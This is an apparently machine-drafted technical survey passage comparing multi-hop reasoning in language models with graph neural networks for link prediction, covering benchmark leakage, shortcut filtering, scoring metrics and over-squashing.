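If a model always works through a chain in order, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found many cases where it didn't. They studied questions of two to four hops that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) had answered correctly. To read a vector, they inserted it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, and checked which entity the model described.

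In Llama 3, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 37 percent of the two-hop questions where both were readable, 46 percent of the three-hop questions and 70 percent of the four-hop questions. On average, the bridge entity still appeared first with two hops, but with four hops the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues therefore describe the answer as the result of several possible routes through the network:

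P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) P(answer | route, question)

One route is to work through the hops in order, and another is to recall the answer directly from the wording of the question. The formula looks like the path view's sum, but its routes are ways of computing an answer rather than chains of edges in a knowledge graph.

The evidence against successive lookups is weaker than the percentages suggest. In GPT-J, the answer appeared later than the first bridge entity on average, even with four hops. An early readable answer may also contribute little to the output. Disturbing the early vectors at the end of the question had a strong effect in GPT-J but a much weaker one in Llama 3, the model with the clearer inversion. The results show that a fixed order is not universal, but they don't show that Llama 3 relies mainly on direct recall.

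*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) also found both stepwise and direct processing in language models. Direct processing was more common when a simple shift in the vector space led from the starting entity to the final answer. This finding and a result from Zhang, Wang and colleagues both connect the lookup view with the idea of a map. In their ordinary transformer, bridge entities had more similar vectors when they shared more incoming or outgoing neighbors.

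The link between grokking and the two-hop circuit is also in dispute. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model with shared layers followed the same steps on familiar kinds of questions before and after grokking. On this account, long training fits memorised facts into an existing structure, and late generalisation and the circuit can each occur without the other.

### Finding the chain

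A defender of the path view can reply that a chained question leaves out the hardest part of predicting a deducible edge, which is finding the rule. With 200 relations, R17 could stand for any of 40,000 two-step chains or eight million three-step chains. A chained question supplies the right chain, so these experiments can't show how a model would find it.

Wang, Yue and colleagues included one task in which the question doesn't reveal the steps. For some people, the training data never stated an age, only whether they were older than, younger than or the same age as certain others. The transformer had to compare the ages of two such people. Each of them appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and the people who could connect them appeared in more than 900. The transformer was right 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

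The model had worked out most of the missing ages during training, although no training example required them. Those ages are deducible edges, and looking up stated facts can't explain them. But the result doesn't establish that the model sums over paths. Each comparison narrows the range of possible ages, and training may have found values that fit all the comparisons at once.

The two views could also describe different parts of the same process. The path formula would describe which chains a model has learned to rely on, and successive lookups would describe how it follows them. But the views still predict different results for isolated facts. In the path formula, the path from Ana through Ben to Chen counts whether or not the model has practised using its second edge. If an ordinary transformer follows the path by successive lookups, it should need that practice, for example from another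 student of Ben's whose R17 edge to Chen is in the training data. Researchers could test this by removing the R17 edges of all Ben's students from the training data and checking whether the model still predicts Chen for Ana.

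## The view that language models predict links from facts about the nodes

The neighbour formulas predict that Chen will be Ana's next co-author because the two share co-authors. A language model might make the same prediction because Ana and Chen both study river floods. Huang and Kim argue that language models predict collaborations from such facts about the two people, with little use of the shape of the network.

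The two methods take different inputs:

from the nodes: score(u, v) = g(xᵤ, xᵥ)

from the network: score(u, v) = s(u, v, A)

Here xᵤ contains the facts about person u, and A is the adjacency matrix. If we delete Chen's papers with Ben and Dara from the graph but keep everyone's profile unchanged, the first score for Ana and Chen stays the same, but their common-neighbour count drops to zero. A GNN usually takes both the node facts and A as inputs.

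In real data, the information in profiles and in the network overlaps. Ana's topics come from her papers, some of which she wrote with Ben, who also wrote with Chen. Researchers who share a co-author therefore tend to share topics, so a predictor that uses only profiles still gets some information about the network.

### Profiles without a graph

Huang and Kim extracted 14.6 million AI papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They split the papers, which had 9.96 million authors and 108.7 million co-author edges, into three periods. The new collaborations to predict came from the last two years of each period. The candidates were pairs of authors from the largest community in the network who had not yet written together but shared at least one co-author.

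The language model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024. For each pair of researchers, it received their names, institutions, paper counts, citation counts and research topics, and had to answer whether the two would collaborate. The prompt contained no information about past co-authorship.

Huang and Kim tested this view on two kinds of sample. The natural samples had 5,000 pairs each and kept true pairs about as rare as they are in the data. The balanced samples had 250 true and 250 false pairs. The scores are AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5.

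| Years predicted | True pairs in natural sample | Language model, natural | Resource allocation, natural | Common neighbours, natural | Language model, balanced | Best neighbour formula, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 47 | 0.714 | 0.805 | 0.682 | 0.658 | 0.538 |
| 2016–17 | 14 | 0.777 | 0.880 | 0.716 | 0.615 | 0.525 |
| 2022–23 | 7 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.758 | 0.601 | 0.533 |

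On the natural samples, the language model scored higher than a plain count of common neighbours but lower than resource allocation. These scores are rough because the samples contain so few true pairs. By a common approximation, the standard error is about 0.04 with 47 true pairs and 0.1 with seven, so the lead over common neighbours could easily be due to chance.

The results are less favourable to the language model on larger samples of 50,000 pairs, where it scored 0.573, 0.694 and 0.707 in the three periods. Node2vec scored 0.781, 0.834 and 0.792 on samples of the same size, close to Adamic-Adar in the first two periods. The gap between the language model and node2vec is wide, although their scores may not come from exactly the same pairs.

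The order reverses on the balanced samples, where the language model's lead over the neighbour formulas is too large to be noise. This is probably because Huang and Kim stratified these samples by Adamic-Adar score. If true and false pairs come in similar numbers from each band of scores, the formula has almost nothing left to distinguish them by. The language model could still tell some true pairs from false ones among pairs with similar network scores, so it had information that the formula lacked. Huang and Kim instead suggest that the rarity of true pairs had given the neighbour formulas an artificial advantage, but that can't be the reason, because AUC doesn't depend on how many true and false pairs there are.

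Its high recall is less impressive because it also answered yes for 60 to 90 percent of the false pairs. It answered yes for 43 of the 47 true pairs in the first natural sample and 13 of the 14 in the second. Even if it answered yes for only 60 percent of the false pairs in the first sample, only about 1.4 percent of its yes answers there would have been right, compared with the 0.9 percent of all pairs that were true.

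The same problem affects a comparison of the 68 true pairs from all three samples. Huang and Kim set the Adamic-Adar threshold at the median score of the true pairs, so the formula had to miss about half of them. The language model caught 27 pairs that Adamic-Adar missed, and Adamic-Adar caught only one that the language model missed. That one pair does fit Huang and Kim's view, because the two researchers shared two co-authors but no topics, and the model gave them a probability of only 0.25.

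### Researchers with no co-author in common

Huang and Kim's most important finding is that roughly 80 percent of new collaborations joined people with no common co-author. The neighbour formulas cannot predict these collaborations. If some of them can be predicted from profiles, a language model could help with most of the problem.

Their test of this is very weak. For each period, they sampled 500 pairs from the 1,000 best-connected authors. Each sample contained only one true pair, except in the third period, which had none and which they left out. With one true pair, AUC is just the share of false pairs that rank below it.

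| Method | 2008–09 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour formulas | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Node2vec, cosine similarity | 0.154 | 0.848 |
| Node2vec, entry-by-entry product | 0.651 | 0.916 |
| Language model | 0.652 | 0.869 |
| Number of shared topics | 0.779 | 0.801 |
| Product of the two citation counts | 0.876 | 0.942 |

Multiplying two citation counts beat the language model both times. Node2vec's cosine score went from 0.154 to 0.848, so the results depend heavily on which pair happened to be the true one. The researchers in the test were also unusual, and the test left out most of the people it was meant to cover. Among researchers with only one earlier co-author, 87 to 91 percent of new collaborations were with someone outside their co-authors' circle, compared with 40 to 51 percent among those with over a thousand earlier co-authors.

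### Topics, dates and memory

Research topics were the most useful part of the profile. Removing them lowered the language model's AUC by 0.047, 0.084 and 0.080 on the samples of 50,000 pairs. The model seems to do more than count matching topics, since it scored 0.714 on the first natural sample, compared with 0.555 for the count alone.

However, the profiles came from a 2024 snapshot. If Ana and Chen wrote a paper together in 2009, it would have added the same topics to both of their profiles, so a model predicting their 2009 collaboration would be using information from the paper itself. Huang and Kim could limit citation counts, paper counts and institutions to the right years, but not topics, which OpenAlex provides only for whole careers. They tried to rebuild Yoshua Bengio's topics from 48 papers published between 2004 and 2007. Depending on the method, zero to four of the top five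 topics matched his career profile.

When Huang and Kim removed topics and limited the other facts to the period, the scores were 0.544, 0.562 and 0.570. The model lost about two thirds of its margin over guessing in the two later periods. Huang and Kim point out that removing topics had a larger effect than restricting the dates, and they conclude that leakage is a minor problem. But the topics may themselves leak, so the effect of removing them doesn't show that leakage is small.

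The model's training data may also have leaked the answers. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 after all three periods had ended, and the prompts included the researchers' names. If the training data contained a joint paper by the two researchers, the model could have recalled the collaboration instead of predicting it.

Huang and Kim also added network statistics to the prompt. On 550 balanced pairs, this lowered the model's AUC from 0.547 to 0.486, and GPT-4o scored 0.467 with the same prompt. The model's answers followed the Adamic-Adar numbers in the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.42, which they call anchoring. They conclude that language models and network formulas should work separately.

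This was a small pilot, and the model was barely better than guessing to begin with. Huang and Kim also mention that in their general evaluation, they chose false pairs from those with the highest Adamic-Adar scores. If they did the same in the pilot, following the numbers would have led to wrong answers, even though the same numbers are a good guide among ordinary candidates. The pilot shows that network information affects the model's predictions, but not that the model is bad at using it.

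### Graph neural networks that also read the text

Huang and Kim did not run a GNN, which could have used both the profiles and the network, and this is the biggest gap in their study. They compared a language model that used only profiles with methods that used only the network, so the type of model and the type of information changed together.

Results on citation networks, where each node is a paper with a title or abstract, suggest how much this matters. *Bridging Semantics and Structure* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a wide range of methods on the same data splits. Its model, BRIDGE-LP, combines text vectors from a pretrained language model with message passing and a simple signal for shared neighbours. The table gives the share of true edges that ranked in the top 50.

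| Hits@50, percent | Cora | PubMed | Arxiv 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamic-Adar | 50.4 | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| Node2vec | 83.1 | 64.0 | 30.2 |
| GCN | 91.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| NCN | 96.2 | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| BRIDGE-LP | 99.9 | 91.7 | 89.2 |

Adamic-Adar, resource allocation and the plain neighbour count had identical scores, which did not rise when the cutoff moved from 50 to 100. Presumably only that share of the true edges connected nodes with a shared neighbour. The GCN scored far higher on Cora and PubMed, so it must have found many edges between papers with no shared neighbour. Huang and Kim recommend a language model for such pairs.

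Text still improves the predictions. When Shao and colleagues removed the direct route from the text vectors to the final prediction, AUC fell by 4 to 6.8 percent on these three datasets. They also argue that shared neighbours and similar text tend to pick out different pairs, which supports Huang and Kim's claim that the two sources complement each other. BRIDGE-LP's lead did not extend to PubMed, where SEAL had a higher MRR (49.0 percent against 35.6), although SEAL's results varied a lot between runs. *PromptGNN-sim* (2026) reports that a GNN combined with a three-billion-parameter Llama model predicts links better than GNNs or BERT-based language models.

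*LINKGPT* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built on Meta's Llama 2. The prompt contained the text of two nodes, a vector summarising each node's neighbourhood, and a vector describing the two nodes' relationship in the graph. The model then answered whether the nodes were connected. On a network of mathematics papers, with 150 candidates for each question, LinkGPT reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 81.0 percent. The best GNN scored 65.7, and plain Llama 2, which had the text but no training on the task, scored 22.9. Random ranking would give about 4, so text alone helped, but far less than text, graph and training together.

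Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, present the strongest case that language models mainly use the text. LLaGA gives a language model the texts of a node's neighbours in a fixed tree layout, with vectors marking each position in the tree. When they replaced this layout with a random sample of neighbours in no particular order, the average link prediction score over six datasets rose slightly, from 81.8 to 83.9 percent. In a second system, replacing a GCN with a network that passes no messages made almost no difference, 75.2 percent against 75.5. Results were similar with a larger model and with titles instead of full descriptions.

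But the graph still determined which texts the model read in Xu and colleagues' first test. A model can infer a lot from the abstracts of a paper's neighbours about where the paper belongs, even if they are in random order. Xu and colleagues also tested prompts with only the central node's text. These prompts did well at classifying nodes, but the link prediction results for LLaGA don't include them. The researchers found that these models make little use of how the neighbours are arranged, which is a narrower claim than that the models need no edges.

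*Model Generalization on Text Attribute Graphs* (2025) shows that combining a language model's text vectors with a graph's edges can predict links well. Its method averages the vectors over neighbours three times and compares the results by cosine similarity. Without training on link prediction, it reached an AUC of 0.975 to 0.989 on seven graphs, while LLaGA, trained only on other tasks, scored between 0.500 and 0.543. The false pairs were random, which makes high scores easier to reach. The language model supplied only the facts about the nodes, and the averaging added information from the edges.

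### Co-authors recalled from memory

A user who asks a chatbot to suggest a collaborator usually provides no profiles, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Audits of these answers show that language models store some co-author edges, mostly those of well-known researchers.

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, gave three models without web search the names and fields of 1,596 researchers and asked for each researcher's co-authors. Measured against OpenAlex, DeepSeek R1 recovered 70 percent of the expected names for highly cited researchers and 35 percent for less cited ones. These figures are too generous because the matching used only surnames and accepted a similarity above 0.6, so "Wang" would match "Yang". With a threshold of 0.9, the scores fall to 33 and 10 percent. Kalhor and Mashhadi also excluded answers with no support in the databases, which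 raises the averages further.

Under the stricter scores, the advantage of highly cited researchers grows from two to one to more than three to one. Kalhor and Mashhadi attribute this to repetition, because reference lists print the names of a much-cited paper's authors side by side many times. If they are right, the model has learned these edges as stated facts. This would be a problem for the strong form of the node view, at least for famous people, and it would make the names in Huang and Kim's prompts harder to ignore.

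Asking models to recommend experts tests their knowledge of the network less directly. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. The people on a list usually had few co-authors in common. But when asked for the top five physicists, or for scientists similar to a famous one, the models often named people who had written together. The models may have stored these edges, or they may have named prominent physicists, who often work with each other.

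Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the audit to 22 models and measured how well the real physicists on each list were connected:

connectedness = 1 + Σ (s/n) log(s/n) / log n

Here n is the number of people on the list, and the sum runs over groups linked by co-authorship, each with s members. A list of five people scores 1 if they form a single group, 0 if nobody is linked, and 0.58 if they form groups of three and two. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the names but had little effect on connectedness. Connectedness rose with model size. Larger models may store more of the network, or they may just name more people from its well-connected core. A comparison with random lists of equally prominent physicists would help separate these explanations.

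### Fame, names and people who do not exist

The bias towards prominent researchers is much clearer. All six models in the audit by Barolo and colleagues favoured senior, productive and highly cited scientists, and Nobel laureates made up about half of one model's recommendations. Researchers based in the United States made up 30 percent of the reference population but more than half of the recommendations. This is a serious weakness for someone looking for a collaborator, since a Nobel laureate is a poor suggestion for most doctoral students.

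Models take some facts from the name itself. When Barolo and colleagues asked for scientists similar to a little-known physicist with a Spanish name, the Llama models returned Latino names. The location in the prompt also affects the answers. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts mentioning South Africa led to less factual lists, while those mentioning Japan led to accurate but uniform lists of highly productive scholars.

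Models also invent people. In the 2025 audit, more than 80 percent of the names matched real physicists when the request was for top experts or for people in a given field or decade, but the share was lower for requests based on seniority or similarity. Some of the unmatched names may belong to real people missing from the database. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compared author names invented by three models with the names of the real authors of 1.9 million papers. English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented authors as among the real ones, but the overall mix of names was similar. When a model can't produce the right name, it seems to produce one that is common in the literature.

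Fame also affects invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found that references to nonexistent papers disproportionately credit prominent and male scholars. Models can also produce a collaboration between two people who don't exist. beSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) reposts a 404 Media report on "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen", whose names appear together in hundreds of AI-generated documents, sometimes as co-authors. Because neither person exists, the pairing can't have come from facts about them or from a real edge. The model must have learned which names sound right for an expert and which names go together.

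### Separating knowledge of nodes from knowledge of edges

One test would replace each name with a random ID, as earlier experiments did for knowledge graphs, and keep the rest of the profile. The model could then no longer recall a particular person's co-authors, so if it did as well as before, it would be working from facts about the nodes. The opposite test would give the model only the names, and any success would have to come from what it had stored about the people, including their edges.

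Names can carry information about nodes too, so the second test needs carefully chosen false pairs. If the true pair is Ana and Chen, the false partner for Ana should match Chen in topics, citation count, country and career stage, but have no connection to Ana's co-authors. A model that uses only facts about the nodes could not distinguish the two candidates. A model that ranked Chen higher would have to be using edges or have memorized the joint paper. Testing only on collaborations that began after the model's training data ends would rule out memorization.

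A GNN should receive the same profiles, frozen at the same date, and run once with the real edges and once with none. The difference would measure how much the edges add for one fixed type of model, which Huang and Kim's comparison could not do. For the language model, the most informative condition would combine random IDs with topics rebuilt from papers published before the prediction period. The model's AUC for 2016–17 was 0.694 with full profiles and 0.562 without topics or later information. A score near 0.694 would be good evidence that it can predict collaborations from what people work on, while a score near 0.562 would suggest that its earlier success came mostly from outcome information in the profiles or training data.

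## Whether scores show inference or shortcuts

A correct answer shows that a model inferred a link only if the model needed other facts to reach that answer. Huang and Kim's language model may have known some collaborations from joint papers in its training text, and many tests of graph neural networks leak answers in similar ways. Researchers also score the two kinds of system on scales that can't be converted into each other, so even sound results can be hard to compare.

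Whether a pattern in the data is a shortcut depends on the question. Suppose most supervisors in a dataset work in Delft. This is useful evidence for predicting a probable edge, such as where a newly appointed supervisor will work. But a model that relied on it to answer where Ben's supervisor works would give the same answer about anyone's supervisor, so a right answer about Ben would not show that the model had used the fact about Chen.

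### Four ways to score one prediction

Suppose an experimenter holds out the edge between Dara and Chen, and a model ranks Dara's possible co-authors as Ana, Eli, Chen and Ben. Chen comes third, but Ana and Eli really are Dara's co-authors, so the model made no mistake by putting them first. Researchers therefore remove all other known true answers before they count, which gives Chen a filtered rank of 1. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, define the filtered rank of a true answer t as

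rank(t) = 1 + Σ I[ s(c) > s(t) ].

Here s is the model's score, and the sum runs over all candidates c that would not form a known true triple. I[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect rank of 1 unless the experimenter broke ties differently.

Filtered mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over the filtered ranks, and Hits@k is the share of questions whose true answer ranks k or better. For a single question, AUC (also called AUROC) is the share of false candidates that the true answer outscores. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions in which the true answer outscores the few wrong options offered.

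Wang, Tan and colleagues chose a ten-option test so that their models would not have to write out an entity's number in the right form. If a model ranks the true answer 500th among the 14,505 entities of FB15K-237, 499 of the other 14,504 score higher. A random wrong option therefore scores lower than the true answer with probability 1 − 499/14,504 = 0.966. The model picks the true answer over nine such options with probability 0.966⁹, or about 0.73.

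| Rank of the true answer | Reciprocal rank | In the top 10 | AUC | Chance of being right with ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 0.091 | no | 0.999 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 0.010 | no | 0.993 | 94.0% |
| 500 | 0.002 | no | 0.966 | 73.0% |
| 7,253 | 0.0001 | no | 0.500 | 0.2% |

No formula can convert average accuracy into mean reciprocal rank (MRR), because models with the same accuracy can have very different MRRs. A model that ranked every true answer 500th would have an accuracy of 73 percent and an MRR of 0.002. A model that ranked the true answer first in 70 percent of questions and guessed at random in the rest would also have an accuracy of 73 percent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), but its MRR would be 0.70.

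A link predictor can have a high AUC and still fail to rank true edges near the top. In *Link Prediction Revisited*, Li (2025) ranked pairs in the protein graph ogbl-ppa by the length of the shortest path between them and got an AUC above 99 percent but a Hits@100 of zero. If there are a million false pairs, a true edge that outscores 99 percent of them still ranks below 10,000, too low to count toward Hits@100. Hits@k also depends on the number of false pairs. The usual test on the citation graph Cora has only about 500, so random ranking would give a Hits@100 of about 20 percent.

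### Reversed facts and easy comparisons

FB15K-237 was created to fix a serious leak in its predecessor, FB15K. Freebase often records a fact in both directions, as a graph might contain both (Ben, has supervisor, Chen) and (Chen, supervises, Ben). The random split of FB15K's triples often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) reports that 70.3 percent of FB15K's test triples had their reverse in the training data.

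Predicting the second version from the first is a valid inference, but it needs only one simple rule. Dettmers and colleagues wrote a program that only looked for pairs of inverse relations. They compared it with ConvE, their own neural network, and with published results for RGCN, a graph neural network.

| Filtered MRR | FB15K | FB15K-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse relations only | 0.660 | 0.010 |
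| ConvE | 0.657 | 0.325 |
| RGCN | 0.696 | 0.248 |

Toutanova and Chen introduced the new dataset in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*. They took the 401 most common relations in FB15K and grouped those whose entity pairs, in either direction, overlapped by at least 97 percent. They kept one relation from each group, which left 237. They also removed every validation and test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training data.

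That last step makes the test stricter but less realistic, as Toutanova and Chen acknowledge. If the training data showed that one researcher supervised another, the test could not include an edge showing that they wrote a paper together, even though predicting that edge would be sensible.

Removing duplicates does not stop a model from guessing common answers. Toutanova and Chen tested a model that used only how often each entity appeared as the head or tail of a relation. It had an MRR of 0.235 on the new dataset, close to the 0.253 of DistMult, which learns a vector for each entity and relation. A score near 0.25 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of inference, though frequency alone can't explain the 0.415 that NBFNet later reached.

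In graphs with only one kind of edge, the false examples are the bigger problem. Li found that most tests compare every true edge with the same random false pairs, almost none of which share a neighbour. A method can then score well just by checking whether two nodes share a neighbour. Li's HeaRT protocol uses 500 false pairs for each true edge, and each false pair keeps one of the edge's two nodes. For an edge between Ana and Chen, half would keep Ana and half would keep Chen. HeaRT chooses the other node in each pair using resource allocation, the similarity of the nodes' features, and a measure related to PageRank.

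Simple methods (fixed formulas, learned node vectors and plain GNNs) took only five of the top-three places across seven datasets with the easier comparisons, but ten with HeaRT. Some of the apparent progress in GNN design therefore came from easy tests. However, HeaRT is biased against resource allocation because it uses that formula to choose false pairs. A plausible false pair is also more likely to be a true edge that nobody recorded.

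### Two-hop questions with one missing edge

Graph researchers also test chained questions on incomplete graphs, which they call complex query answering. They keep only questions whose answers depend on at least one edge missing from the training graph. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, found that only one edge was missing for 98.1 percent of the two-hop question-answer pairs in the standard FB15K-237 test. In the question about Ben's supervisor, for example, the training graph might already contain the edge from Ben to Chen, so the model would only have to predict Delft. Only 0.1 percent of the three-hop pairs required the model to predict all three edges.

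When a random split hides a small share of a graph's edges, nearly all the two-hop paths it breaks lose only one edge. Suppose an experimenter hides one edge in 20. Out of 400 two-hop paths, about 361 will keep both edges, 38 will lose one, and one will lose both. After the experimenter discards the complete paths, 38 of the remaining 39 need only one prediction.

The average score is then a poor measure of performance on the harder questions. GNN-QE, a graph neural network for this task, had an MRR of 0.118 on all three-hop pairs and 0.120 on those with one missing edge, but only 0.048 on those with three missing edges. Gregucci and colleagues built new tests with equal numbers of easier and harder pairs, and GNN-QE's score on two-hop questions fell from 0.147 to 0.052.

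*Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compared models on these new tests with a method that needs no training. When asked which town Ben's supervisor works in, the method replaces Ben with "anyone" and counts how many paths from a person to a supervisor to a workplace end in each town. It breaks ties with even broader counts. It therefore ranks the towns in the same order whoever the question is about.

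On three-hop questions about FB15K-237, the counting method had an MRR of 0.039, almost the same as GNN-QE's 0.040. On two-hop questions about ICEWS18, a graph of dated political events, it scored 0.016 and GNN-QE scored 0.009. Brunink and colleagues conclude that no neural model consistently does better than counting. Their results support this, but the conclusion slightly understates the performance of QTO, which combines a link predictor with the known edges. QTO beat counting in 20 of 21 comparisons and lost the other by 0.002. The neural models also gave different top answers from the counting method, and combining the two improved the results, so the models were not simply guessing common answers. On long chains, though, every score was too low to say that any method followed the chain reliably.

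### Shortcuts in ordinary text

A sentence that mentions two entities is good evidence that some relation connects them. Toutanova and Chen added links from web sentences to their training graph, each labelled with the words that connected the two names. This raised the MRR of a model based on direct links and frequencies from 0.193 to 0.396 for test pairs that appeared together in a sentence. Language models train on sentences like these, so they can learn to associate the two ends of a chain without using the bridge entity.

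Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The right answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 games. But a model may give this answer without using the year, either because Johansson's name often appears near the country's or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

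Yang and colleagues tried to exclude both shortcuts. They started with about 100,000 two-hop questions built from Wikidata facts and left out those whose answer was also linked more directly to the person or university, such as questions about an event's host country when the person was born in that country. They also dropped names that gave away the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington. To find these, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone.

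They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training datasets. If any name for the first entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer, they discarded the question. This left about 32,000 questions. They then removed some of the questions that had a year as the bridge, which brought the final set to 7,232.

As a further check during testing, the researchers removed the name from each question, so the one about Johansson would mention only the birth year of "the person". If a model answered both versions correctly, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates. The final score was the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both single facts.

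GPT-4o answered 84.5 percent of these questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 5.7 percent when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 6.7 percent. Their overall scores were low, at 7.6 and 8.4 percent, mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions had a year as the bridge. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have averaged about 45 percent. GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent on the full set when it could write a chain of thought.

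The high country scores are evidence of real latent reasoning, although they rest on at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues searched Google for pages that mentioned both entities in a question. Removing the questions with such pages lowered the scores of the five models they could compare by an average of only about 3 percent of their original value. They suggest that the country scores may be high because models see facts about countries combined more often during training. This would fit experiments in which small transformers could use a fact as a second step only after practice, but nobody has tested the explanation on pretraining data. The models date from 2024, and Ryan Greenblatt has since tested newer ones on a different dataset.

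When Yang and colleagues built a similar set of questions without the filters against shortcuts, average scores were about three times as high. They also found that for 85 percent of the questions in an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training dataset.

However, a shared document shows only that a shortcut was possible, and the model may still have followed the chain. The check with the name removed can also make scores too low, because it excludes guessable questions only when the model answers the full version correctly.

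Better evidence comes from OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model. Because its training data is public, Yang and colleagues could confirm that the two entities had never appeared together in any sequence it trained on. Of 110 suitable questions, OLMo answered 13 correctly at some point during training, and in 12 of these cases it had learned both single facts first. The success rate is low, but co-occurrence can't explain the successes.

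### Where the shortcuts correspond

| Shortcut | Test on a graph | Test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The training data links the two ends directly | A reversed or duplicate triple | The first entity and the answer in one document |
| The answer is common | An entity that often fills that place in the relation | The model is right even without the name |
| The wrong options are easy to reject | Random pairs with no shared neighbour | Random entities in a ten-option test |
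| The question needs fewer steps than it seems to | All but one of the edges are in the graph | The name gives away the bridge entity |

The two entries in the top row match only loosely, because a reversed triple implies the answer, while a document that mentions both entities may not state how they are connected.

A larger mismatch between the two-hop tests is in which questions they include. Yang and colleagues count only questions for which the model already knows both facts. If those facts were edges in a training graph, Gregucci and colleagues would call the question trivial, since a program could look up the answer, and graph researchers would leave it out. Because GPT-4o had to join facts it knew while GNN-QE had to predict missing ones, GPT-4o's 84.5 percent and GNN-QE's MRR of 0.052 would not measure the same ability even on the same scale.

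### A checklist for a fair comparison

To compare the two systems at predicting missing edges, researchers would need to meet six conditions:

1. Both systems learn from the same graph and receive the same descriptions of its entities. If the language model has also trained on web text, its result belongs in a separate column.
2. Both have the same held-out edges and the same edges available during the test. Li found that Neo-GNN, a graph neural network, scored 66.1 percent on the co-authorship graph ogbl-collab instead of the published 57.5. The original test had left out the validation edges that other methods were allowed to use.
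3. Both rank every entity in the graph, with the same filtering and the same rule for ties. A frequency count that ignores the entity in the question provides the baseline.
4. If ranking every entity costs too much, both face the same hard negatives. The researchers choose these by several measures, so that no competing method is at a special disadvantage.
5. For probable edges, the training data ends before the test period begins. Gregucci and colleagues split ICEWS18 this way, and the best MRR for a single missing edge was 0.166, compared with 0.467 on FB15K-237, although the graphs also differ in other respects. The cutoff has to cover the language model's training text and the entity descriptions too, unlike the career-long topics in Huang and Kim's study.
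6. The researchers search the language model's training text for each held-out fact, in both directions and under every name for its entities. They report results separately for pairs that appear together and pairs that don't. With a model like OLMo they can search everything it read, while for most commercial models they can only search a substitute.

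## How many hops language models take without writing them down

A graph neural network needs one more layer for each additional hop, whereas a language model's ability to join facts from memory depends on the facts as well as on the number of layers. The best models of 2025 could often take two hops between familiar facts without writing anything down, but failed at four. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, seems to manage four or five.

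### Distance in a graph neural network

In the example co-authorship graph, Ben and Eli are three steps apart. NBFNet starts from Ben and passes messages along one edge per layer, so with two layers Eli's vector would contain no information about Ben. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) calls this under-reaching. A third layer would let information about Ben reach Eli, but each added layer also brings in information from many more nodes.

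*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) estimates that if every node has k neighbours, a node's vector depends on about kˡ nodes after l layers. In a network where each person has ten co-authors, that means about 10 people after one layer, 100 after two, 1,000 after three and 10,000 after four. The numbers are smaller in real networks because people share co-authors. But the vector stays the same size, so a vector of 100 numbers has ten numbers for each person after one layer and one for every hundred people after four.

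Alon and Yahav named the resulting loss of information over-squashing. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) describes it in terms of how much node j's starting vector affects node i's vector after ℓ layers:

influence = ‖ ∂hᵢ(ℓ) / ∂hⱼ(0) ‖

Over-squashing means that this influence falls rapidly with distance. In the earlier calculation for Ana's next co-author, raising Ana's starting value by 1 raised Ben's value by 0.1 but Chen's by only 0.02. Narrow connections weaken the influence further. For example, everything that reaches Eli has to pass through Dara.

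To measure the effect, Alon and Yahav built a task on binary trees. Each leaf has a letter and a number, and the network has to return the letter of the leaf whose number matches the root's. The pairing of letters and numbers changes with every tree, so the root needs information from all the leaves. A GCN fitted its training examples perfectly up to depth three, with eight leaves, but got only 70 percent right at depth four. GAT, which uses attention to weight incoming messages, also fitted them perfectly at depth four. It can ignore one of the root's two branches, so it has half as many leaves to compress and can handle one more level. None of the networks fitted the data perfectly at depth five. These scores are on the training examples, so the errors weren't caused by a failure to generalise.

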